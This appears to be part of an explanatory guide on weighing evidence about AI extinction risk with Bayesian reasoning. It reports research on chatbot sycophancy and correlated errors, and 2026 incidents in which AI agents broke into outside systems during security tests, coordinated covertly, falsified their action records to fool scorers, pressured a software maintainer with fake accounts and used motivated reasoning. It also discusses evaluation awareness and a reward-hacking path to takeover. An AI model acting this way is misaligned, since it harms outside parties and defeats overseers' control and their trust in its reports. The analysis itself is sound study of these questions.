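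People who reason perfectly can go wrong too, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates users who start at 50% on some question and update by the rules of probability. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the correct answer. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make something up.

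Half the users of a chatbot that was always sycophantic became 99% sure of something false, compared with hardly any users of an impartial chatbot. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Only 40% of the facts support the false view, but when a user states that view, the chatbot can choose between two facts, and at least one of them supports it 64% of the time. A user who thinks the chatbot picks at random gives each supporting fact a Bayes factor of 1.5 and gradually becomes sure of the false view.

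If the user knew that the chatbot always chose facts this way, they could correct for it. A supporting fact would have a factor of only 1.3, because a true view would get support 84% of the time and a false one 64%. A contrary fact would have a factor of 0.44 instead of 0.67, since the chatbot would report one only if it had found no supporting fact. Real users don't know how often a chatbot flatters them. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who suspected flattery and had to estimate how common it was. Far fewer of them ended up deluded than users who did not suspect it, but still more than with an impartial chatbot. They soon noticed a chatbot that constantly made things up to please them, but found it harder to detect one that only selected convenient truths.

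The simulated users hear only from the chatbot. An experiment with real decisions had a more reassuring result. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. People said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

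People moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. This may explain why the two experiments had different results. The chatbot in the number puzzle rarely showed people anything that contradicted their guess, while the chatbot in this experiment still raised many objections. Neither experiment covered extinction, a subject on which some users have firm views and no user can find out that they were wrong.

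### Asking from both sides

Readers can test a chatbot by asking it the same question neutrally, then as a worried user, and then as a sceptic. Each version should specify the same event and time period, and should be asked in a new conversation with memory of earlier chats switched off.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | What is the probability that AI causes human extinction within ten years? |
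| Worried | I'm convinced AI will kill everyone within ten years. What probability would you give it? |
| Sceptical | I'm convinced that AI killing everyone within ten years is a fantasy. What probability would you give it? |

Chatbots' answers vary at random, so it helps to ask each version of the question several times. Suppose the typical answers are 5%, 15% and 1%. The odds given to the worried user (15%) are then more than 17 times those given to the sceptic (1%), although only the user's opinion has changed. This factor is much larger than the 4.75 for Ana's evidence, so neither user should move towards the figure they were given.

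Testing a chatbot for flattery from only one side of a question can mislead. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, put both sides of 25 topics to a small, older model, Llama 3 8B. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually disagreed with users who preferred films, so it had a stable preference, which could have looked like flattery if only the first side had been tested. On seven topics, including cats against dogs, it mostly agreed with both sides. It almost never accepted clear falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. A chatbot that corrects clear falsehoods may therefore still flatter users on matters of opinion, and the probability of extinction is much closer to those.

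If a chatbot gives 5% every time, the reader can rule out simple flattery. But the figure may only summarize what people have written about AI, or reflect a company's decision about how its chatbot should answer. The chatbot might well have given the same figure whether or not AI was going to kill everyone, so someone who has already read widely about the subject should hardly change their estimate.

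Wording affects ordinary questions too. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that sycophancy increases as users move from questions to statements to convictions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that models yield more to an opinion introduced with "I think" than to one attributed to someone else. A user is therefore more likely to get a less biased answer by asking a plain question without giving their own view.

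Telling the chatbot not to flatter is less reliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tried an instruction that included the words "Do not be sycophantic". It reduced sycophancy somewhat in some models, increased it in others and changed little overall. Arguing with a chatbot until it gives in, as Sanders did, is no better, because many models will abandon a correct answer if the user keeps objecting.

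### Asking several chatbots

Someone who distrusts one chatbot might ask five and look for agreement. This helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

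On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure of this:

similarity = (how often the models are both right or both wrong − how often they would be by chance) ÷ (1 − how often they would be by chance)

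If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. A user who sees them agree can then be almost 99% sure of the answer. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, which is a similarity of 0.5, they are both right on 85.5% and both wrong on 5.5%, and the user should be only 94% sure. With a similarity of 1, the user should be only 90% sure, the same as with one model.

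Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models newer than those they tested may therefore be even less independent of each other.

A second chatbot is also a poor judge of the first one's answer. When Goel and colleagues had models grade each other, the graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. One large Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model a higher mark than it gave a more accurate Llama model.

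Chatbots probably share some mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text, which on extinction includes the arguments of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Marcus. Asking five chatbots is therefore like asking five readers of the same report, and, as with correlated experts, adding more soon stops helping. Chatbots may also share a tendency to flatter. If a worried user asks all five the same leading question, they could all agree with the user for that reason alone.

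### Checking the answer online

People are not very good at looking the answer up, which is the obvious remedy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers gave a first estimate, saw the answer of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always.

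After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Someone who judged the evidence correctly would on average have lost confidence in the wrong answers. The research helped somewhat, since people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But they ended up with 73% to 74% of their answers correct, and copying the model every time would have scored 75%.

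Half of them also had a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. When the answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

People often reported finding nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support. How much support it gives depends on how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose a person with no legal training has a 95% chance of finding nothing against a correct answer in 20 minutes, and an 80% chance of finding nothing against a wrong one. Finding nothing then has a Bayes factor of only 1.2, which would raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 78%.

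People who check a chatbot's opinion about extinction can easily find support for any answer. A search will turn up Hinton and Christiano if the chatbot gave an alarming figure, or Marcus and LeCun if it gave a soothing one. They would do better to search first for the strongest case against its answer.

### What a conversation can supply

A chatbot can still be very useful to someone who ignores its verdict. It can explain an unfamiliar argument, answer questions about each step and name the people who have defended or attacked it. A chatbot's tendency to flatter doesn't affect whether an argument it passes on is sound, and a reader can check whether a source exists and supports the claim.

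Suppose Clara, who puts the risk at 0.1%, asks a chatbot for the best argument against her view and where to read it. The chatbot explains instrumental convergence, one of the ideas Field asked experts about, and names a paper. Clara reads the paper and judges the argument for herself. If she gives it a Bayes factor of 3, her estimate rises to 0.3%. It would have risen just as far if a friend or a library catalogue had led her to the same paper, and the chatbot's own opinion of the argument adds almost no evidence.

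The chatbot still chose what to show her, and it can mislead her by selecting facts even if they are all true. She should therefore start a fresh conversation and ask for the best reply to the paper, without saying which side she is on. If the reply exposes a flaw, she can lower her factor of 3. If the chatbot offers only weak replies, that is slight evidence for the argument, though weaker than if a critic like Marcus had tried hard to refute it and failed.

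## What a model's observed behaviour is evidence of

Clara learns almost nothing from a chatbot's opinion about extinction, because the chatbot might say the same thing whether or not she is in danger. She can learn more from what AI models do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, placed several models partway through a simulated cyberattack on a software developer who had nothing to do with their task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all of the models, when asked, consistently answered that continuing would harm a real person. When the models were left to continue the task, some attacked often, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

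Nobody could have told from the answers which model would attack, so the answers had a Bayes factor of about one on that question. The difference was visible only in the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training meant to make a model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

Behaviour can mislead too, because the same act can have several causes. A driver who runs a red light may ignore traffic laws in general, may be in a hurry, or may have waited ten minutes at a stuck light. A witness who wants to know which explanation is right has to ask how likely each kind of driver was to run the light.

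### Three explanations for one attack

Suppose an AI agent working on a security exercise attacks a computer system outside the exercise. It may have a lasting disposition to override limits, which would show up in many other settings. It may be reckless in pursuing an assigned task, ignoring limits only when they block its way. Or the test may be at fault, perhaps because the testers told the agent that everything it could reach was simulated. Each of these is a possible main cause, since real incidents can have more than one.

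posterior of an explanation = (its prior × chance of the behaviour if it is true) ÷ (sum of the same product for all the explanations)

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener initially assigns probabilities of 20% to a disposition, 50% to recklessness and 30% to a faulty test, and thinks the attack had a 60%, 40% and 30% chance under these explanations, respectively. Multiplying each explanation's two probabilities gives 0.12, 0.20 and 0.09, which add up to 0.41. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives updated probabilities of 29%, 49% and 22%. Even if the attack looks shocking, it raises the probability of a disposition by only nine points, because it was also fairly likely under the other two explanations.

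The testers then rerun the exercise with the fault fixed. They tell the agent plainly that the outside system is real and off limits, but the agent attacks it again.

| Main cause | Prior | Chance of the attack | After the attack | Chance of attacking again in the replay | After the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting disposition to override limits | 20% | 60% | 29% | 80% | 47% |
| Recklessness in an assigned task | 50% | 40% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
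| Fault in the test | 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% | 4% |

The replay nearly rules out a faulty test, since an agent misled only by the fault would rarely attack again once the testers had fixed the test. But a second attack is only 1.6 times as likely from an agent disposed to override limits as from a reckless one, so the listener still can't tell which of the two it is.

The testers could separate these explanations by giving the agent an easy task and a limit that doesn't get in its way, which removes the motive for overriding it. Suppose an agent with the disposition has a 30% chance of still overriding the limit, a reckless agent 3%, and an agent misled by the original test 1%. If the agent overrides the limit, the probability that it has the disposition rises from 47% to 90%, and if it keeps to the limit, the probability falls to 39%.

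### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

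The test was certainly faulty. The isolation failed, and many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI hadn't set up that check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

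But the fault doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. That fits reckless pursuit of a score. But some agents also volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks, which looks more like loyalty to a group than single-minded pursuit of an assignment. The sacrifice may have been small, since the recruiting agents often chose volunteers with little budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose.

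The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them from small-scale tests. In every case it saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Someone who hears only that AI agents falsified their records would probably assume they were trying to fool people.

The 700 attackers should count as fewer than 700 separate observations because they ran on a handful of models and read the same message board, which made them more like followers in a cascade. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never appeared on the board. We don't know whether those agents would have joined in if they had found the board.

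METR agreed with OpenAI not to investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to those questions would best distinguish a lasting disposition from recklessness. METR also had no access to the main model involved, and relied on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read most of the transcripts. Its findings are therefore much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

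One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get, but presented this as a personal view rather than a finding of the investigation. METR wants fuller inquiries into root causes. The Decoder reports that these inquiries could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct.

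### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own account of them.

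Much of the new evidence came from the most serious incident, in which a model called Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the information it had received during the run, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5's output had clearly identified the system as real after only 1% of its actions.

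Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real made it say the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%. It went outside the exercise in about 45% of the replays either way. If the model had gone ahead only because it took the target for a simulation, this evidence should have made it stop more often.

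Other replays are evidence against a fixed disposition to override limits. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the same route, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped it 90% of the time if it came just before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. An agent determined to override limits would presumably have ignored the reminder in both cases.

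Anthropic now blames recklessness and *biased reasoning*, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had any goal other than solving the exercise, or that they tried to hide what they did. A company has a motive to blame a test's set-up rather than its own product, so Anthropic's September explanation is more credible than its July one. But Anthropic is still judging its own models, and it has asked METR to investigate independently.

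The other models behaved differently in similar conditions. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model also attacked outside systems, but stopped as soon as it realised that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the run, however, the model usually carried on. A single run can therefore make a model look better or worse than it usually behaves.

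Developers don't always find an explanation. In October OpenAI admitted that it couldn't satisfactorily explain two cases of misconduct by its agents. A listener who also can't explain such a case should keep some probability on each of the three causes.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

AISI also had an incident in late July, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. As far as AISI knows, no harm resulted. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Cyber Daily, it had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that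 AISI didn't yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

To find out, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, this time in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, removed words that wrongly suggested the maintainer was simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some replays they let the model continue, and in others they stopped to ask it about the maintainer.

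Once about four of the statements had been added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 added, it still went on with the attack in all 25 replays. This result would be unlikely if the test were faulty, because the testers had corrected the misleading information and the model's answers showed that it could use the correction.

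When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 continued attacking in three replays out of 25. They find it concerning that the instruction didn't always work. But it cut the rate of attack from 100% to 12%, which suggests that the model responds to a limit if someone states it clearly enough. That fits recklessness better than a disposition to override limits. All of these replays began partway through an attack, so they don't measure how readily the model starts one.

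The gap between words and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in conditions where they said attacking would harm a real person. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

A model can show a gap like this without lying. People also give sound advice they don't follow, and a model answering a question is in a different situation from one in the middle of a task. There is some evidence that a model's answers depend on who it thinks will read them. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that its operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Even so, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being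 misleading.

In separate tests, UK AISI gave models a record of earlier work that included reasoning about sabotage, and checked whether they continued it. When an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did so, it presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Anthropic models. AISI doesn't know what explains the difference.

The reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. In 90% of its answers, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers' projects also contain one. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic released the model in June of that year. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion.

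Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 such arguments, all of which favoured continuing the attack. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. In the terms used for people, Mythos 5 treated evidence with a Bayes factor of about one as if it had a large factor, always in the same direction. Motivated reasoning can mislead both the people and the software that check a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitoring software on its own incidents and found that the software would have failed to flag the one involving Mythos 5, because it treated the model's claim that nothing real was at stake as true.

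### How security experts read the incidents

Security specialists tend to see a familiar problem in these incidents. Dinaburg described the incidents so far as generally security incidents, and told Hall that better security practices may be the more attainable place to start. He wouldn't predict the future, and he admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne worries more about scale. People built today's defences against human attackers, who have to sleep, and Aggarwal expects thousands of motivated agents working together will eventually find a way in.

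Hall writes that Coxon and Hubinger see the same break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Coxon said the attack on Hugging Face helped prompt him to speak out, but stressed that the problem was broader. Hubinger had called the risk from existing models low, so for him the incidents matter mostly for what they suggest about later systems.

These two readings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic agrees with the security experts that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Poor isolation explains how the incidents were possible, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking in AISI's replays while Opus 5.5, given the same information, did not. Dinaburg is mostly talking about what would have prevented the damage, while Coxon and Hubinger are mostly talking about what such models might do when nothing stops them.

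A listener can therefore accept nearly everything the security experts say about the incidents without concluding that the models are harmless. Even if the models were reckless, they may not have had aims of their own.

### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise specified a target and included a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

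| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
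| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical difficulties it met or expected. GPT-5.5 might therefore have gone further if the attack had been easier.

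The results also depend heavily on the design of the test. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% and 0.3% in the table. The two tests counted different actions, but each on its own would give a very different impression of these models.

Anthropic's later models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but it is unclear how far this shows that they are safer. They were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. Because of this *evaluation awareness* (a model's recognition that it is being tested), Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

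Good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is safe if an unsafe model would have behaved well too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model behaves well in 95% of its runs, while an unsafe model behaves well in 95% of the runs in which it recognises the test and 40% of the rest. If an unsafe model would not recognise the test, a good run has a Bayes factor of 95/40, or about 2.4, in favour of safety. If it would recognise the test, the factor is one, and a thousand more good runs of the same kind would add nothing. If it would recognise half of its tests, the factor is 95/67.5, or about 1.4.

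Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but models don't write down everything that affects what they do. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, it said 45% of the time that it was a test of alignment, but its written reasoning mentioned this only 2% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. The true rate of recognition during the task could be between the two figures or outside them.

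Bad behaviour can also be harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is in a simulation, because attacking a target that doesn't exist hurts nobody. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet than its 32% suggests. However, its instructions prohibited those attacks even within the simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, because models also classify real situations as simulated. Mythos 5 did so in July while it was attacking real people, and OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model that attacks whenever it classifies a situation as simulated is dangerous if it often misclassifies real ones.

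### What researchers on AI scheming can learn from research on apes

"Recognise", "decide" and "motivated reasoning" are words for people, and they can make a finding about a model sound stronger than it is. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who also work at AISI, made this complaint about research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, was published a year before the incidents described above.

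"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and delighted researchers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace shared the excitement until he recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and begged for an orange. Nobody had asked how often an ape signing more or less at random would produce something that looked clever.

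Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in work on AI. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

They also object that many studies have no proper control condition, so nobody can tell how a model that isn't scheming would have behaved. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The researchers took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but it is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. Another study counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though they may just have been bad moves. A Bayes factor compares how likely the behaviour is if the model is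 scheming with how likely it is if the model isn't, and such studies estimate only the first.

The story around an experiment can make an ordinary result sound sinister. If researchers tell a model both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down, it will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with desserts. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, may waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

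Their final complaint is about how researchers describe models' behaviour. One paper on how models behave during training uses forms of the word "pretending" 137 times, although it isn't clear what pretending means for a system that can take on any number of roles. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray people on stage is weak evidence of how the actor behaves at home. They also suspect confirmation bias, because a small, close-knit group of people who were already worried about AI wrote most of the papers.

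They write that they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously, and they accept that some studies already use good ones.

Researchers who study scheming have some good replies. One example is enough to refute the claim that models never do something, and a well-known study of insider trading by an AI model claims to offer only this kind of proof. The objection about contrived stories is also weaker against the incidents of 2026, because nobody designed those tests to tempt a model into attacking strangers. And even if a model is only playing a role, as the comparison with an actor suggests, it does real harm when it breaks into someone's computer.

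Researchers can also derive testable predictions from everyday language about beliefs and goals. In July Anthropic explained its incidents by saying that Claude believed its targets were part of a simulation. Summerfield and colleagues distrust this kind of mentalistic claim, but it implies that the model should behave differently when given stronger evidence that a target is real. Anthropic tested this prediction, found that it mostly failed, and dropped the explanation.

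The replays by Anthropic and AISI come closest to the standard that Summerfield and colleagues set. Both varied what the model was told about its situation, compared the results with a baseline and reported how often each outcome occurred. But AISI used Opus 5, one of the models in the study, to classify the results, and it tested only cybersecurity tasks, so we don't know whether Mythos 5 reasons as badly about anything else. METR's investigation partly meets the standard. METR counted messages, agents and altered records rather than relying on a few remarkable quotations, but it had no comparison group and couldn't rerun the main model.

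### Why striking transcripts mislead

Most people learn about this research from a few quotations. They may have seen one agent's reaction to discovering the message board, which began "OH MY GOD!" The quotation is real, and METR says such excitement was common. But readers usually can't tell whether a quotation is typical, or how many dull transcripts someone read to find it.

Suppose a company runs a model 1,000 times and publishes the most alarming transcript. If the model does something alarming in one run in ten, the company is almost certain to find an example. If the rate is one in a thousand, the company still has a 63% chance of finding one. An alarming published transcript therefore has a Bayes factor of only about 1.6 in favour of the higher rate. If the company had picked one run at random and that run had been alarming, the factor would have been 100. With 10,000 runs, the company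 would almost certainly find an example at either rate, so the published transcript would be almost no evidence about which rate is right.

A company that publishes only its model's best moments misleads in the same way. If Anthropic had released only the transcript in which its research model realised the truth and stopped, readers would have judged the model more favourably than the replays justify.

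Järviniemi and colleagues say they chose their excerpts for clarity from a small number of random examples that their software had flagged, and they publish rates alongside the excerpts. To judge an excerpt published without a rate, a reader needs to know how many runs there were and who chose the excerpt.

The total should include only runs in which a model had the chance to misbehave, though. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and it searched about 481 million transcripts without finding others as serious. Its first scan flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts as possibly involving the internet, and in most of the rest a model probably had no chance to attack anyone outside. Dividing seven by 481 million would therefore probably understate how often models behave this way when they can.

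A more useful figure comes from runs in which the model had both the means and a motive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. This rate applies to one model with internet access, no cyber safeguards and a task with no apparent solution, and it can't be carried over to a chatbot helping someone write a letter.

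## How far present behaviour should move an estimate of extinction

A listener who takes the darkest view of the 2026 incidents may be nearly certain that some current models have a lasting disposition to override limits. Much more would have to happen before that disposition killed everyone, and the incidents provide much less evidence about those later steps.

### From a misbehaving model to extinction

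For a trait in today's models to cause human extinction, four things must happen:

1. The trait persists in much stronger systems.
2. The safeguards around those systems fail.
3. One or more of the systems gain enough power to kill everyone.
4. The result is extinction and not a lesser harm, such as a disaster that most people survive.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described one such path to Patel in August 2026. Models already cheat to get high scores in training. When companies detect cheating, they train the models not to do it, which may teach them to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. AI systems then take over more of the companies' research, and people understand less of it. Eventually some systems find that seizing control is a more reliable way to get a high score than doing the work.

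Patel doubted that this path would end with people losing control. An AI aiming only for a high score could hack the company's servers and stop there. And long before any AI could take over the world, one might kill a thousand people to raise quarterly profits, which would shock society into acting. Greenblatt thought companies would respond to the server hack by strengthening their servers and training against such behaviour, which might leave them with systems that plan further ahead. But Greenblatt presented this path as only one possibility, and could also imagine companies solving each problem along it. Even if people did lose control, they might survive.

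Some invented numbers show how much the later steps weaken the evidence. Suppose much stronger systems have a 60% chance of having the trait if today's models have it, and a 30% chance if they don't, since later training could produce it afresh. If they have it, there is a 50% chance that safeguards fail, then a 50% chance that the systems gain enough power, and then a 60% chance that the result is extinction. The last three figures multiply to 15%:

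chance of extinction by this path = chance that stronger systems have the trait × 15%

The probability of extinction by this path is then 9% if today's models have the trait and 4.5% if they don't. A listener who is 20% sure that they have it should put the probability at 5.4%. In the earlier example of an agent that attacked outside its exercise, three tests raised the probability of the trait from 20% to 90%. That should raise the listener's estimate of extinction by this path to 8.6%. The tests multiplied the odds of the trait by 36 but the odds of extinction by only 1.6, and even certainty about the trait would raise the estimate only to 9%.

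An incident can also be evidence about the later steps. OpenAI's isolation failed before the attack on Hugging Face. If that leads a listener to raise their probability of safeguards failing from 50% to 60%, their estimate of extinction should be 10.3%. But companies can learn from a public failure, and if the listener thinks the attack will make them careful enough to lower that probability to 40%, the estimate should be 6.8%. People who agree about what the agents did can therefore reasonably disagree about how much it should change the estimate.

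### Why evidence has to count both ways

Whatever numbers a listener uses, their possible future estimates must balance around their present one:

prior = (chance of seeing the evidence × posterior if they see it) + (chance of not seeing it × posterior if they don't)

Ana's estimates fit this rule when she planned to move her estimate to 43% if a company delayed its model and to 11% if it didn't. The rule holds because every case in which AI kills everyone occurs either with the evidence or without it, so the two groups must add up to the total.

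Suppose a listener puts extinction at 10%, and thinks a serious incident in the coming year is 90% likely if AI is going to kill everyone and 70% likely if it isn't. Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 end in extinction. The incident happens in 90 of those and in 630 of the other 900, so a listener who sees it should raise the estimate to 90/720, or 12.5%. If there is no incident, 10 of the remaining 280 worlds end in extinction, and the estimate should fall to about 3.6%. The incident has a 72% chance of happening, so the average of the two new estimates, weighted by their chances, is the original 10%.

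The listener expected an incident, so a year without one changes their estimate more than an incident does. For the same reason, someone who has long predicted that models will misbehave should not be much more worried when one does.

A worried person might raise their estimate from 10% to 12.5% after an incident, but to 15% after a quiet year, reasoning that the models must be hiding something. Since both outcomes would raise the estimate, this person already has reason to be above 12.5% before the year begins.

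Some sceptics make the opposite mistake by dismissing every incident as a bug, which gives it a Bayes factor of one. The absence of an incident then also has a Bayes factor of one, so these sceptics can't cite a quiet year as a reason to relax. Anyone who would lower their estimate from 10% to 3.6% after a quiet year has to raise it to 12.5% after an incident.

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can follow the rule and still barely react, moving only to 0.13% after the incident. Ten such incidents, if conditionally independent, would move a listener from 10% to 58%, but ten that came from the same flaw in training would be little more evidence than one.

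### When to distrust good behaviour

A listener can distrust good behaviour without breaking the rule, because a dangerous model that recognises a test may pass it as reliably as a safe one.

Good behaviour can be a bad sign. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has learned to please its graders, and that a perfect score on a safety test is 60% likely if it has and 30% likely if it hasn't. A perfect score then raises that chance to 18%, while an imperfect score lowers it to 6%. Anyone who treats a perfect score as evidence that a model has learned to please its graders must therefore treat an imperfect score as some evidence that it hasn't.

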